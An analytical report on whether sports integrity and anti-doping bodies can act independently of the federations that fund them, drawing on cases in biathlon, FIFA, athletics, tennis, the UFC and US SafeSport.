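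Anders Besseberg of Norway led the International Biathlon Union from 1993 to 2018. Økokrim, Norway's economic crime prosecutor, said in *Former biathlon president sentenced to 3 years in prison for aggravated corruption* that he had a strong influence on decisions important to athletes. Between 2009 and 2018 he took bribes that included watches, hunting trips, prostitutes and the use of a leased car. The trial court had "no doubt that he has acted in favor of Russia", Newsday reported. An outside review that the union commissioned had concluded in 2021 that Besseberg had no real interest in protecting the sport from cheating.

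The biathlon case began when a confidential source went to WADA, according to a WADA statement in The Inquisitor Magazine's *Nordic Noir 5*. Austrian police tapped telephones and in 2018 raided the union's offices, and Besseberg stepped down. An appeal court sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered the confiscation of just over a million Norwegian kroner, two watches and his hunting trophies. The sentence became final when Norway's Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Økokrim's *Refusal to hear appeal to the Supreme Court*.

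The criminal case proves more about the gifts Besseberg received than about what he did in return. The appeal court's reasons, as the prosecutors quote them, concern the size of the benefits, the harm to the union's reputation and the breach of trust. They don't list any doping cases that he stopped. The union has since set up a separate integrity unit, as athletics did.

### FIFA

FIFA, football's world federation, had committees that were supposed to be independent of its leadership. By 2017 Cornel Borbély led its ethics investigations and Hans-Joachim Eckert headed the panel that judged the cases. Miguel Maduro, a Portuguese law professor, chaired the governance committee, which checked whether candidates were eligible for office.

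In March 2017 Maduro's committee barred Vitaly Mutko from standing again for the FIFA Council, the body that sets FIFA's policy. Mutko was a deputy prime minister of Russia, which was about to host the 2018 World Cup, and FIFA's rules required political neutrality. Two months later, the Council did not nominate Maduro, Borbély or Eckert for new terms. FIFA's congress of member associations elects the chairs from the Council's nominees, so all three lost their posts without being dismissed.

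Maduro told British members of parliament that September that FIFA's leaders had pressed him to let Mutko stand. Joseph Weiler, another law professor, resigned from the governance committee over Maduro's removal. He and Maduro later wrote a chapter about their time inside FIFA for Geeraert and van Eekeren's book. Borbély and Eckert protested that they had hundreds of cases pending.

FIFA said the new chairs were recognised experts who better reflected the geographic and gender diversity of an international organisation. The diversity argument has some basis, since the three departing chairs were all European men and one of their successors was a Colombian woman. But it does not explain why FIFA had to replace all three at once, with so many investigations open. Whatever the motive, the new chairs could see that they might lose their jobs after an unwelcome decision.

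### The survey of athletes in 2011

Scandals show only the doping that somebody exposed, so Rolf Ulrich and colleagues used anonymous surveys to estimate how much went undetected. WADA commissioned the work. They questioned athletes at two events in 2011, when Diack was still running athletics: the World Athletics Championships in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

The researchers used a technique called randomised response, which lets people answer honestly without incriminating themselves. In one version, each athlete privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one or a two answers a harmless question, such as whether their mother's birthday falls in the first half of the year. Everyone else says whether they have doped in the past year. Nobody else knows which question an athlete answered, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that athlete doped.

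The researchers can still work out the overall rate. Suppose 46% of athletes say yes. A third of all the athletes answered the birthday question, and about half of those would have said yes, which accounts for about 17 percentage points. The remaining 29 points come from the two-thirds who answered the doping question. The estimated doping rate is 29 divided by 67, or about 44%.

*Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* summarises a study of 2,167 athletes by Ulrich and colleagues. Their estimates of doping were far above the rates of positive tests.

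| Event | Estimated doping in the past year | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| World Championships | 43.6% | 0.5% |
| Pan-Arab Games | 57.1% | 3.6% |

The gap between the survey estimates and the rates of positive tests does not measure cover-ups, because a test at a championship cannot detect most drugs that an athlete stopped taking months earlier, and a careful doper can pass tests that an honest laboratory carries out properly. The estimates also depend on athletes understanding and following the instructions. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) revisited the estimates using a second set of anonymous questions from the same events, which gave much lower figures, though still well above the rates of positive tests. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) then compared the two methods, but the exact rate remains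 in dispute.

The study did not appear in a journal until 2017, six years after the survey. In 2015 the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works, accused the IAAF of blocking publication. The IAAF denied vetoing the paper and said it had serious reservations about the researchers' interpretation of the results. A British parliamentary committee published the manuscript that year anyway. The IAAF's reservations may have been sincere, given that other researchers later questioned the estimates. But earlier publication would have let those researchers examine the data while the IAAF was still holding back the Russian cases.

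### Money or control

No president in these scandals cut an anti-doping budget to stop a case. Verbruggen's trusted colleagues made the decisions, Diack moved the Russian files to an adviser, and FIFA's Council left inconvenient people off a list of nominees. A president has no need to threaten the budget of a department that already takes orders, so these cases don't show that budget threats are harmless.

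Cycling comes closest to a test of whether separate funding is enough to make an integrity unit independent. In March 2008 the UCI created the Cycling Anti-Doping Foundation, because teams and race organisers were helping to pay for testing and did not want the UCI to handle their money. The foundation was legally separate and had its own finances, but its staff stayed in the UCI's offices on UCI contracts, and McQuaid, the UCI president, chaired its board. Marty and colleagues found that very little changed in how the anti-doping work ran. Seven months after the foundation began, McQuaid let Armstrong return early. Interference ended only after 2013, when McQuaid gave up the chair, a board with no UCI officials took over and the UCI got new leadership. These changes came too close together to tell which mattered most, but separating the money achieved little while the president kept control.

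In athletics and biathlon, people who wanted lenient treatment paid the leaders personally. A guaranteed budget for the anti-doping department would not have stopped these bribes. Taking away the president's power to influence the outcome of cases would have done more, because that power made the bribes worth paying. In cycling, the temptation to be lenient came from the income that a star brought to the whole sport, and it would have existed without any bribes.

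These five federations are not a fair sample, because a federation that polices itself honestly or hides its cases successfully causes no scandal. Their record therefore cannot show how often self-policing fails, only that failures can last for years. Besseberg took bribes for about nine years before the police raid, and the full story of Armstrong's certificate took more than 13 years to emerge.

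Outsiders or informants began the exposure of all four doping scandals. Journalists began it in athletics and weightlifting, and a confidential source did in biathlon. In cycling, *L'Équipe* came close to exposing the scandal seven years before Armstrong's teammates gave evidence. WADA, the backstop, played an important part in two of the cases, but it set up its athletics commission only after ARD's broadcast, and it relied on police to get the evidence in biathlon.

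The Marty commission lacked the police's powers to tap telephones and search offices, and it could not compel anyone to talk, so some of its questions went unanswered. Three people told it that the UCI's leaders had concealed positive tests by three riders between 1996 and 1999. The commission found no trace of these tests in the UCI's archives and could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. At the time, laboratories sent their results only to the federation, except at the Olympic Games, and only the federation could match a sample number to a rider's name.

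## Has a unit paid by its own federation enforced the rules against that federation's interests?

After the Diack scandal, World Athletics handed its doping and corruption cases to a new body, the Athletics Integrity Unit, which began work in April 2017. The federation still pays most of the unit's costs, but the unit has banned some of the sport's biggest names, sometimes at awkward moments for the federation. There is much less evidence about how it would treat the federation's own leaders.

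### Control of the unit

World Athletics keeps several important powers, so its description of the unit as a "fully independent entity" (World Athletics, 2026) is an overstatement. The table is based on the *Athletics Integrity Unit Rules* (World Athletics, 2023). Some details may have changed, because World Athletics' *Book of Rules* lists a newer version dated 25 September 2026.

| Decision | Who makes it |
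|---|---|
| Appointing the unit's five voting board members | Congress, the assembly of national federations, on a panel's recommendation |
| Hiring and dismissing the unit's head | The unit's board |
| Hiring and dismissing other staff | The head |
| Charging an official with corruption | The head, with the board's approval |
| Setting the unit's annual funding | World Athletics' Executive Board |
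| Letting the unit keep unspent money | World Athletics' Executive Board |
| Punishing a national federation | World Athletics' Council, on the unit's recommendation |
| Amending the unit's rules | World Athletics' Council |

The five voting members must be independent of World Athletics. The head of the unit and a member of the Council, which makes the sport's policy, sit with them but cannot vote. A panel that vets all athletics officials must clear any new head of the unit, but nobody else at the federation has a say in the appointment.

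The unit must work from separate premises and keep its files confidential from World Athletics "in all material respects". It has to tell the Council about a significant case only once the case is public. Giving a president's adviser a list of pending cases, as staff did under Diack, would now break the rules. But the Council member on the unit's board could still leak information, because that member may attend and speak when the board discusses whether to charge someone, even a Council colleague. Secrecy then depends on that member obeying the rule that forbids board members to pass on what they learn.

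The board is probably most vulnerable at reappointment. All five voting members serve until after the 2027 congress, according to World Athletics' *Integrity Unit Board*. Before then, a member can lose the seat only by failing a vetting check or by breaching their duties seriously or repeatedly. But the Council chooses two of the three members of the panel that recommends candidates, though one of the two must be independent of the federation. A Council that disliked the board could therefore try to keep its members off the list of candidates, as FIFA's Council did with its ethics chairs. It would have to persuade the panel first and then Congress, whose members are the national federations that the unit also polices.

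The Council has been able to amend the unit's rules since the IAAF (2017) first adopted them. It cannot abolish the unit by changing those rules, because the federation's constitution requires the unit to exist and sets the make-up of its board.

Legally, the unit is part of World Athletics. The federation employs the unit's staff, owns its name and logo, and includes the unit's accounts in its own. The unit prosecutes cases in the federation's name. It has a good deal of operational independence, but other people run the organisation it belongs to.

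### The unit's money

The Executive Board, which handles the federation's business affairs, sets the unit's funding each year. The unit sends it a request with an annual plan, a budget and a three-year forecast. The board must decide before the financial year starts, so it cannot weaken the unit by approving the budget late. It must also estimate the unit's funding for the following three years, but the estimate is not binding. The constitution requires that the unit have enough money to do its job but does not specify an amount.

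If the unit underspends, it must explain why, and it can keep the unspent money only if the Executive Board consents. It therefore cannot decide on its own to build up a reserve for a year when the federation cuts its funding or a wealthy defendant hires expensive lawyers.

The Athletics Integrity Unit spent $11.9 million in 2024, according to its *AIU Annual Report 2024*. It received $3.8 million from other sources, leaving a net cost of $8.1 million, about two-thirds of the total. Staff and testing accounted for about three-quarters of the spending. Legal and disciplinary work cost $627,000, and investigations and intelligence cost $305,000, not counting salaries.

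Much of the outside income pays for testing in road running. It comes from race organisers, including the World Marathon Majors, a group of the biggest city marathons. Athletes, their agents and the shoe companies adidas, ASICS and Nike also contribute. The rest includes expenses recovered from the Russian federation and money linked to a project to strengthen anti-doping in Kenya.

These contributors have their own reasons to want stars treated leniently, because marathons need famous runners and shoe companies sponsor many of them. But no single contributor can threaten the unit as the federation can. The outside income would not have covered the unit's $4.6 million staff bill, so the unit could not have lasted long without World Athletics.

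The head earned about $417,500 in salary and housing allowance. The head would lose a lot if dismissed, but only the unit's own board can do that. The board's chair, David Howman, who ran WADA until 2016, received $35,000, and the other board members received $15,000 each. The Council sets the policy on board members' pay.

The money the Executive Board allocates to the unit is also supposed to cover the work of the disciplinary tribunal that hears the unit's cases. An accused athlete could reasonably object that the unit prosecuting them also holds the tribunal's budget.

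### Cases against athletes

On 15 September 2026, World Athletics' Council chose Nairobi to host the 2029 World Championships, the first in Africa, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. Two days later, a laboratory in Cologne reported EPO in a blood sample from Peres Jepchirchir, Kenya's reigning world marathon champion. The unit suspended her on 20 October and banned her for three years on 18 November.

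CITIUS Mag's *Peres Jepchirchir Banned Three Years For EPO, Stripped Of Sydney Marathon Title* reports that Jepchirchir gave blood and urine in Kapsabet, Kenya, on 17 July. Her main blood sample was too small to analyse, so in September the laboratory split the reserve sample in two in front of an independent witness. Her four urine samples were all too dilute, but the laboratory analysed two and found EPO in both. Jepchirchir told investigators that she had never injected EPO, but signed an admission a week later, which cut her ban from four years to three. She also lost the Sydney Marathon title she had won in August.

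The first positive result arrived after the Council had voted on a host, so the unit had none to hold back before the vote. Hiding it after that would have been risky, because laboratories now report positive findings to WADA as well as to the organisation handling the case. The ban is therefore fairly weak evidence of independence. The July test is better evidence, because a federation that wanted to protect a champion could have chosen not to test her before a major race, and a half-hearted overseer could have given up on the blood sample when the first part of it proved unusable.

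The ban embarrassed a federation that had just awarded Kenya its main event, but the damage so far seems limited. World Athletics has since confirmed the dates of the Nairobi championships (*Baku to host 2028 World U20 Championships*). The Sydney race lost its winner after helping to pay for extra out-of-competition testing. Mile. A Minute.'s *Jepchirchir, Loleo banned for EPO, Korir gets six years for abnormalities* (2026) quotes the race's director, Wayne Larden, as saying that "this case is exactly why that investment matters". Some funders evidently think catching a famous cheat is worth the bad publicity.

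According to The Express Tribune's *Jepchirchir gets 3-year ban for doping* (2026), the unit has suspended or banned more than 140 Kenyans since 2017, including Jepchirchir and Ruth Chepngetich, the women's marathon world record holder. It has also punished stars from other countries and events. In 2024 it won a case against Thiago Braz of Brazil, the 2016 Olympic pole vault champion.

The unit handled 100 cases against international-level athletes in 2024. At least 20 of these concerned missed tests, abnormal biological passports, tampering, or old evidence of doping in Russia, and did not begin with a laboratory finding. A unit that wanted to avoid trouble could most easily ignore such cases, because outsiders would have no laboratory report to ask about.

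Athletes defeated the unit three times that year. The hurdler Tobi Amusan and the steeplechaser Norah Jeruto, both world champions in 2022, successfully defended cases against them. Three Brazilians won an appeal over their right to compete at the Paris Olympics, which rules on their national federation's anti-doping duties had put at risk. These defeats suggest that the tribunals don't automatically side with the unit, even if the unit's funding also covers one of them. Few of the 100 cases reached a contested hearing, so the unit's loss rate in those hearings was higher than 3%. The unit itself issued 56 of the 68 first-instance decisions on international athletes.

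None of these figures shows how much doping the unit misses. A rise in cases could mean the unit is catching a larger share of dopers or more athletes are doping. Despite its problems, the anonymous survey in 2011 addressed more directly how common doping was. In its 2024 report, the unit counts 2,648 articles that mentioned it around the Paris Games and rates 98% of the coverage as favourable, but it does not estimate undetected doping.

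It does publish how often it and the national agencies tested the 1,876 athletes who went to Paris. They gave an average of 5.4 samples each before the Games, and all but seven of the 319 finalists had been tested outside competition. National agencies carried out 61% of the out-of-competition tests. Publishing these figures makes it harder to protect a star by never testing her, but the figures cannot show whether the testers came at the right time or the laboratory looked for the right drug.

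The unit tested more in 2025 than ever before, but many fans are still reluctant to trust fast performances, according to Carveth's *The AIU Tested More In 2025 Than Ever Before*. After the Jepchirchir ban, the unit's head, Brett Clothier, credited the Kenyan authorities with a lot of progress but said there was "still a long way to go". In its annual report, the unit argues that major news organisations are starting to treat its many cases as a success for athletics instead of a disgrace. If sponsors come to agree, the federation will have less reason to want cases buried.

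### Cases against national federations

The Athletics Integrity Unit cannot punish a national federation itself. Under its *National Federation Anti Doping Obligations*, the unit can help a federation that neglects its anti-doping duties to improve, or refer the federation to the Council for sanction.

It took the second course with Bahrain. At the Tokyo Olympics, two Bahraini athletes broke the rules by receiving transfusions of other people's blood. The country's athletics association had also employed a coach between 2019 and 2021 who was serving a doping ban. The unit investigated for 18 months and charged the association in December 2023. Eastleigh Voice's *World Athletics Council endorses AIU's sanctions on Bahrain* lists the penalties that the association accepted:

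- no more than ten athletes at the 2024 Olympics and the same limit at the 2025 World Championships
- no entries in other World Athletics Series events for 12 months from June 2024
- no recruitment of foreign athletes until 2027
- more than $7.3 million of its own spending to reduce the risk of doping and corruption

These are severe penalties for a small team, especially one that recruits abroad. But the association had admitted the charges and begun reforms, and Howman praised its "genuine contrition". The Council endorsed the unit's recommendation, so the case did not bring the unit into conflict with its funder. The Council might not have agreed to limit the United States, which brings in much more television and sponsorship money, to ten athletes.

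The unit also looks for invented or manipulated results, which can help athletes qualify for championships. Before the Paris Games it investigated 115 suspicious results and pursued 12 of them with World Athletics, which annulled some. It had placed eight federations on a watch list for manipulation and removed them all, with conditions, at the end of 2024.

### Cases against officials

The unit's annual report for 2024 lists only six cases unrelated to doping, all of them about harassment, abuse or the protection of athletes. None concerned bribery or an election, though corruption investigations can remain secret for years, so some may have been under way. The published cases are overwhelmingly about athletes.

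The unit acted against Ahmad Al Kamali, the president of the United Arab Emirates' athletics federation, who was standing for vice-president of World Athletics in 2019. The day before the vote, an official of Oceania's regional association received an invitation to a dinner planned for the day after the vote. The unit alleged that Al Kamali was offering a gift to that official and, indirectly, to the association's members, who would be voting. Al Kamali first replied that the dinner would take place only after the congress and that the invitation had been cancelled. He later said that somebody else had made the invitation without his knowledge.

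On 25 September 2019, the unit asked the disciplinary tribunal's chairman, Michael Beloff, to suspend Al Kamali. It argued that it would be unfair to the other candidates if he won and then turned out to be ineligible. Beloff agreed the same day, according to the IAAF Disciplinary Tribunal's *Decision of the Disciplinary Tribunal* (2019). The suspension kept Al Kamali out of the election. It was a precaution while the unit investigated, and Beloff did not find him guilty of anything.

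Al Kamali's later ban was a separate matter, decided by the World Athletics Ethics Board rather than the unit. In December 2020 the Board found that he had offered gifts to delegates at a meeting in Addis Ababa in March 2015, ahead of that year's elections. Reuters reported that the gifts were watches. The Board banned him for six months and fined him 5,000 Swiss francs. On appeal, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2021) agreed that he had broken the rules for candidates, but found that the gifts were of small value. It therefore rejected a second violation and cancelled the fine, but upheld the ban.

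Only the 2019 suspension is evidence about the unit. The unit's staff were willing to disrupt an election for one of the most senior posts in the sport, and they persuaded an outside lawyer within a day. But a candidate for vice-president has far less power over the unit than a sitting president. Sebastian Coe has been president of World Athletics for the unit's entire existence, and as far as anyone knows, the unit has never had grounds to charge him.

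If the unit ever had grounds to charge a president, its head would need the support of most of the five independent board members. The president could not dismiss any of them or see the file, but would sit on the Executive Board that sets the unit's next budget. WADA's right of appeal does not cover bribery allegations, so there would also be less outside pressure to bring the case. If the unit did not act, the police and prosecutors could still step in, as they did with Diack.

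### Biathlon's smaller unit

Biathlon set up its own integrity unit after the Besseberg scandal. The lawyer Louise Reilly chairs its board, and Greg McKenna heads the unit. Like the athletics unit, it depends on its sport for money.

The Biathlon Integrity Unit's recent work has centred on prevention. Its *BIU Annual Report* (2026) covers targeted testing before the 2026 Winter Olympics, a trial of voice analysis, and a new governance framework for national federations. Prevention may help athletes more than prosecution, but it is a poor test of independence because education and welfare programmes seldom lead to a federation losing a star athlete or a president.

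The Biathlon Integrity Unit's work with outside investigators is more relevant to a case like Besseberg's. The unit reports closer cooperation with law enforcement and national anti-doping agencies in *BIU publishes Annual Report 2024-25*. Police have powers that the unit lacks, and they could continue an investigation even if the biathlon union cut the unit's budget.

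## Does it help to share the bill, serve many clients or fix the payment by law?

The integrity units in athletics and biathlon each depend mainly on one federation, which could cut their funding without asking anyone else. Other arrangements in sport make this harder. Tennis splits the cost of its overseer among seven organisations. Dozens of federations buy anti-doping services from the same agency. In the United States, a federal law obliges the Olympic committee to pay for investigations of abuse.

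### Tennis splits the bill

The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) deals with doping and match-fixing. Its seven funders are the men's tour (ATP), the women's tour (WTA), the International Tennis Federation (ITF, now called World Tennis) and the organisers of the four Grand Slam tournaments. According to ITIA's *Annual Review 2025*, the agency had 50 staff and spent $16.3 million that year, and each funder paid a seventh, or about $2.3 million. If one funder withheld its whole share, the agency would lose about 14% of its income, and that funder would have to justify itself to the other six.

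The agency grew out of a scandal in January 2016, when BuzzFeed News and the BBC accused tennis of ignoring evidence that leading players fixed matches. The governing bodies appointed three lawyers to investigate. Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin (2018), in *Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis*, found no cover-up by the governing bodies or by the Tennis Integrity Unit, the agency's predecessor. But they thought the unit had been understaffed and too cautious. The unit had no betting analyst and had not acted on 45 matches that an earlier review had flagged for further examination.

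The funders had always given the unit the money it requested. Its supervisory board had left it alone out of deference to its independence, so nobody pressed it to do more. Restraint by a funder can evidently lead to weak enforcement too.

The old unit was not a separate legal entity, and its staff were ITF employees who worked in the ITF's building. Lewis and colleagues recommended a separate organisation with its own premises and a chief executive chosen by a board on which five independent members would have one vote each and four funders' representatives half a vote each. The funders' representatives would then need the support of two independent members to win a vote, rather than the one they would need if all nine members had full votes.

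The panel first proposed that the funders' payments be irrevocable and unconditional. The funders objected that any responsible funder must be able to approve spending. The panel then settled on a compromise in which the funders could reject a whole budget but could not strike out parts of it. If they rejected it, the previous year's budget would apply again. Under this rule, funders who resented an investigation could not abolish the investigator's job. They could freeze the total, but with inflation at 3%, a freeze at $16.3 million would cost the agency only about half a million dollars in the first year.

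The governing bodies had already accepted a "more independent" unit in principle in a joint statement, Roland-Garros' *Governing bodies of tennis support IRP Interim Report*. The ITIA began work in 2021, and ITIA's *Who we are* shows that its board has five independent members, including the chair, alongside the funders' representatives. According to its 2025 review, the board and the funders set the budget together. The review does not mention the fallback to the previous year's figure.

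The funders also have seats on the board's committees. In 2025 the ITF's president helped review the annual budget. He and an ATP executive sat on the five-member committee that recommends independent directors and the chief executive, although independent members outnumbered them. People from the funders' side held four of the six places on the committee that interprets the rules. That committee's work includes weighing "the balance between commercial opportunities and integrity safeguards".

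### The Sinner and Świątek cases

In 2024 the agency brought doping cases against Jannik Sinner and Iga Świątek, who were both ranked world number one that year. The dates come from ITIA's *Annual Review 2024*.

| | Jannik Sinner | Iga Świątek |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Clostebol, a steroid | Trimetazidine, a heart drug |
| Samples taken | 10 and 18 March | 12 August |
| Provisional suspensions | 4–5 April and 17–20 April | 12 September–4 October |
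| Explanation | Contact with a medicine his physiotherapist had used | Contaminated melatonin tablets |
| First outcome | Tribunal found no fault | One-month ban, by agreement |
| Public announcement | 20 August | 28 November |

The public learned of Sinner's positive tests more than four months after he did, and he played several big tournaments in between. Other players complained of favouritism. In February 2025 Novak Djokovic said that many players believed stars got better treatment, and that access to the best lawyers could affect the result. The agency's chair, Jennie Price, replied that the process was the same for a player ranked number one or 1001.

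Other cases offer some support to both sides. Marco Bortolotti, a little-known Italian player, also tested positive for clostebol and escaped a ban because he was not at fault. But Tara Moore, a British doubles player who blamed contaminated meat, was suspended for 19 months before a tribunal cleared her in 2023. The agency appealed against her acquittal but not against Sinner's. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the appeal and banned Moore for four years, so the appeal had merit, but the contrast helps explain why lower-ranked players are suspicious.

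Star players also benefited from being able to respond quickly. Sinner challenged each suspension on the day he received it, with witness statements ready. Most players cannot assemble lawyers and scientists that quickly. Reuters' *Tennis-Building trust crucial, says tennis's anti-doping agency* (2025) reported that the agency's chief executive, Karen Moorhouse, made improving trust a priority after these cases. That October the agency began a trial of financial help and free legal support (Reuters, *Tennis-Players get financial lifeline from ITIA in doping and corruption cases*, 2025). This addresses the most plausible form of the complaint, that players had unequal resources under the same rules.

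The funders of tennis did not decide the final outcome of the Sinner case. WADA appealed against the finding that Sinner bore no fault, and sought a ban of one to two years. In February 2025 it settled for a three-month ban, which Sinner served without missing a Grand Slam tournament.

The cases are modest evidence that the agency is independent. It charged two of the sport's most valuable players within six months, although it could not easily have hidden the results from WADA. Nothing published shows that a funder intervened for either player.

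### The players' association complaint

The Professional Tennis Players Association, which Djokovic co-founded, accuses the agency of being too harsh. In its *Antitrust Complaint Pursuant to Article 7 of Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2025), sent to the European Commission on 18 March, it calls the agency "an arm of the Governing Bodies" and alleges that investigators searched players' phones too widely and questioned them for hours without lawyers.

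The association infers that the funders are in control partly because they hold four seats on the board. This is a weak argument, since the independent members hold five. The association also represents the people the agency polices, who have their own reasons to want gentler investigators. Even so, an overseer that is independent of its funders can treat athletes unfairly, and a board without funders' representatives would not prevent that.

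The association's US legal action originally named the agency too, according to the law firm Withers. Front Office Sports' *Players Suing Tennis Begin Negotiations With Grand Slams* reported that the players dropped the agency and the ITF from the case in 2025. MLex's *Tennis players file second amended US antitrust claims against ATP, WTA* (2025) lists the defendants that September as the two tours and the organisers of the four Grand Slams. Shah's *Tennis Australia Breaks Free from the Pack* (2026) reports that Tennis Australia then settled and that Djokovic left the association in January 2026.

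On 1 October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case against the remaining defendants (Merklin, 2026, *Tennis Beyond the Headlines*). The dispute is now mainly about prize money and competition between tournaments, so it is unlikely to settle how independent the agency is.

### Selling the data, punishing the players

Tennis players are forbidden to bet on the sport, but the sport earns money by making betting easier. In 2011 the ITF began selling live scores to Sportradar, a sports data company. Bookmakers need live scores to offer bets during a match. Lewis and colleagues found that the deals had opened tens of thousands of extra matches to betting at the lowest level of the professional game, and that the ITF had not properly considered the consequences beforehand.

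Players at that level are easy to tempt. Of about 14,000 nominal professionals in 2018, only the top 250 to 350 earned enough to break even. A player can lose a single game on purpose for a gambler and still win the match. In 2025 the agency punished 47 people for corruption. One of them, Quentin Folliot of France, whom it linked to a criminal network, received a 20-year ban. The agency also recorded 68 alerts about suspicious betting, all but two from events below the main tours. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because most matches take place at that level.

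The sponsorship rules had a similar double standard. Players could not accept sponsorship from betting companies, but governing bodies and tournaments could. The panel recommended that governing bodies and tournaments stop accepting it too. The agency does enforce its sponsorship rules against some people in management. It fined James Blake, the director of the Miami Open, $56,250 for an unintentional breach (ITIA, *James Blake fined for breaching tennis sponsorship rules*).

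The panel wanted the ITF to stop selling data from its $15,000 tournaments and the other governing bodies to replace some of the lost income. Bookmakers were evidently still taking bets at that level in 2025, because the agency received 16 alerts from men's $15,000 events alone.

The ITF had a reasonable defence for selling match data. It spends much of the money on developing young players, and gamblers can also use unofficial scores. A contract for official data can at least oblige bookmakers to help investigators. But an agency that can ban players for fixing matches and cannot stop the data sales can address only part of the problem. Splitting the agency's costs among more funders does not help, because the tours and the Grand Slams also profit from betting data.

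### One agency, many clients

The International Testing Agency (ITA) is a non-profit foundation in Lausanne that runs anti-doping programmes for federations and event organisers. The International Olympic Committee led its creation and helped pay for its launch in 2018. The agency now charges its clients fees.

A federation can hand over almost all its anti-doping work to the International Testing Agency (ITA), including test planning, sample collection, medical exemptions and the prosecution of cases. But the federation remains responsible for the result under the World Anti-Doping Code. In 2025 the agency worked for more than 80 partners, took 41,770 samples from 17,300 athletes and processed 483 potential violations (ITA, 2026).

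If all 80 clients paid the same, losing one would cost the agency just over 1% of its income. But some clients are much bigger than others, and the Olympic committee matters more than any small federation, both as a client and as a source of money for the other clients. The total of 483 potential violations cannot show whether the agency is as strict with large clients as with small ones.

Weightlifting provides better evidence. The agency brought the case that ended in Tamás Aján's life ban, even though it was working for his former federation. But he had already resigned, and its new leaders had good reason to distance themselves from him.

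A client still decides how much testing to buy. If a federation pays for 200 tests a year, the agency can choose the athletes well but cannot run 2,000 tests. A client can also switch to another agency when its contract ends. The UCI did this in 2021, when it moved cycling's anti-doping work from its own foundation to the International Testing Agency. That move arguably made the testers more independent of the UCI, but a federation could also switch to find a more lenient agency.

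### The UFC changes its testers

The UFC, the biggest promoter of mixed martial arts, hired the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) in 2015. The two parted at the end of 2023 after a dispute involving Conor McGregor, the UFC's most popular fighter.

McGregor had been out of the testing programme while recovering from a broken leg. The UFC's policy required a returning fighter to be available for testing for six months before competing, much like the rule that the UCI waived for Lance Armstrong. McGregor rejoined the programme on 8 October 2023. According to USADA, the UFC said the next day that it would not renew their contract, despite a productive meeting about renewal in May. USADA said the relationship had become untenable because UFC leaders had questioned its insistence on the six-month rule.

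Hunter Campbell, a senior UFC executive, called this account false. He said the UFC had always intended McGregor to wait six months and had decided to change its programme for other reasons. The UFC hired a private company, Drug Free Sport International, to collect samples and chose a former FBI agent, George Piro, to run the new programme.

Later events support Campbell on the narrow question of McGregor's return. The UFC scheduled his next fight for June 2024, well after the six months were over, and he withdrew with a broken toe. In 2025 the new programme banned him for 18 months for missing three tests. But USADA had some reason to worry, because in 2016 the UFC waived a similar waiting period for Brock Lesnar, who then failed drug tests.

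Neither account changes how much power the UFC had. It could replace its overseer when the contract expired, and WADA could not object, because the UFC has not signed the Code. State athletic commissions, which license fights, were the main remaining check. USADA could risk criticising its client in public partly because it also had a federal grant and money from the US Olympic and Paralympic Committee. A company that relied on the UFC for most of its income would have found this much harder. Having many clients therefore protects the overseer better than it protects any one client's athletes, whose overseer may be replaced.

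### A payment required by law

The US Center for SafeSport investigates sexual, physical and emotional abuse in American Olympic and Paralympic sport. It opened in 2017, when the public was learning that Larry Nassar, a doctor for the national gymnastics team, had abused hundreds of athletes while sports officials failed to stop him.

A 2020 law requires the US Olympic and Paralympic Committee to pay the center $20 million a year. If the committee pays late, the center can sue for an extra $20,000 for each day of delay, or $7.3 million over a year. The law also bars the committee from interfering in investigations. Levies on companies rest on the same idea, that a funder cannot threaten to withhold money it is legally bound to pay.

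The law guarantees the payment, but it may not be enough. By 2024 the center was receiving around 150 reports a week, or nearly 8,000 a year, so the compulsory payment came to roughly $2,600 a report. The law does not raise the sum with prices or with the number of reports, so the center can become weaker even if the committee pays everything it owes.

Athletes have complained that investigations take years and that the center closes some cases without deciding whether abuse took place. Some accused coaches also complain about the delays. The center damaged its reputation by hiring Jason Krasley, a former police officer whom prosecutors later charged with rape and with stealing money seized in a drug raid. It dismissed him in 2024, and its chief executive, Ju'Riese Colón, left in April 2025 after senators began asking questions about his hiring.

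A commission created by Congress reported in 2024 that many athletes did not trust the center, partly because the Olympic movement paid for it, and recommended public funding. The legal protection against financial retaliation was already strong, though, and public money by itself would not shorten investigations or improve the vetting of staff. It would mainly reassure athletes who are afraid to report abuse to a body that their sport pays for. That could matter a good deal, because the center cannot investigate unreported abuse.

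### What the funders can still do

Each arrangement weakens only some of a funder's means of influence.

| Arrangement | What it makes harder | What funders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared funding (tennis) | Punishing the overseer through one funder's budget cut | Act together, sit on its committees and keep profitable practices outside its control |
| Many clients (International Testing Agency) | Threatening the overseer's survival by withdrawing one contract | Buy little testing, or hire someone else |
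| Payment fixed by law (SafeSport) | Cutting or delaying the money, or replacing the overseer | Let a fixed sum fall behind the workload |

A fixed legal payment gives the best protection against retaliation, but it needs a legislature with authority over the funder. International federations answer to no single legislature, so they would have to bind themselves by contract. The tennis panel comes close to this with its rule that the previous year's budget carries over if a new one is rejected. A federation with only one integrity unit could adopt the same rule without finding new funders.

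## Does government money make a watchdog independent?

Most of the funders described so far are sports bodies, which can lose money when stars fail tests. Governments do not sell tickets or sponsorship, so public money removes that reason to protect them. But a government may want its own athletes to win medals, and its disputes with other countries can extend to anti-doping.

### WADA's two funders

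Governments and the Olympic movement each provide half of WADA's core funding. They also hold roughly equal numbers of seats on the Executive Committee, which makes most policy decisions, and the Foundation Board, which approves the budget and elects the president. Neither side can outvote the other. The current president, Witold Bańka, was Poland's sports minister until 2019.

WADA's Foundation Board approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027 at a meeting in Kazakhstan on 26 November 2026, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). Among contributing countries, the United States has the largest bill, nearly $4 million for 2026, while Botswana and Benin each owe $1,365.

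The Olympic movement matches what governments pay WADA, so WADA can lose two dollars for every dollar a government withholds. If the Olympic movement withheld its match, US non-payment would cost WADA nearly $8 million a year, about a seventh of its 2027 budget. Each funder of the tennis agency provides the same share of that agency's budget.

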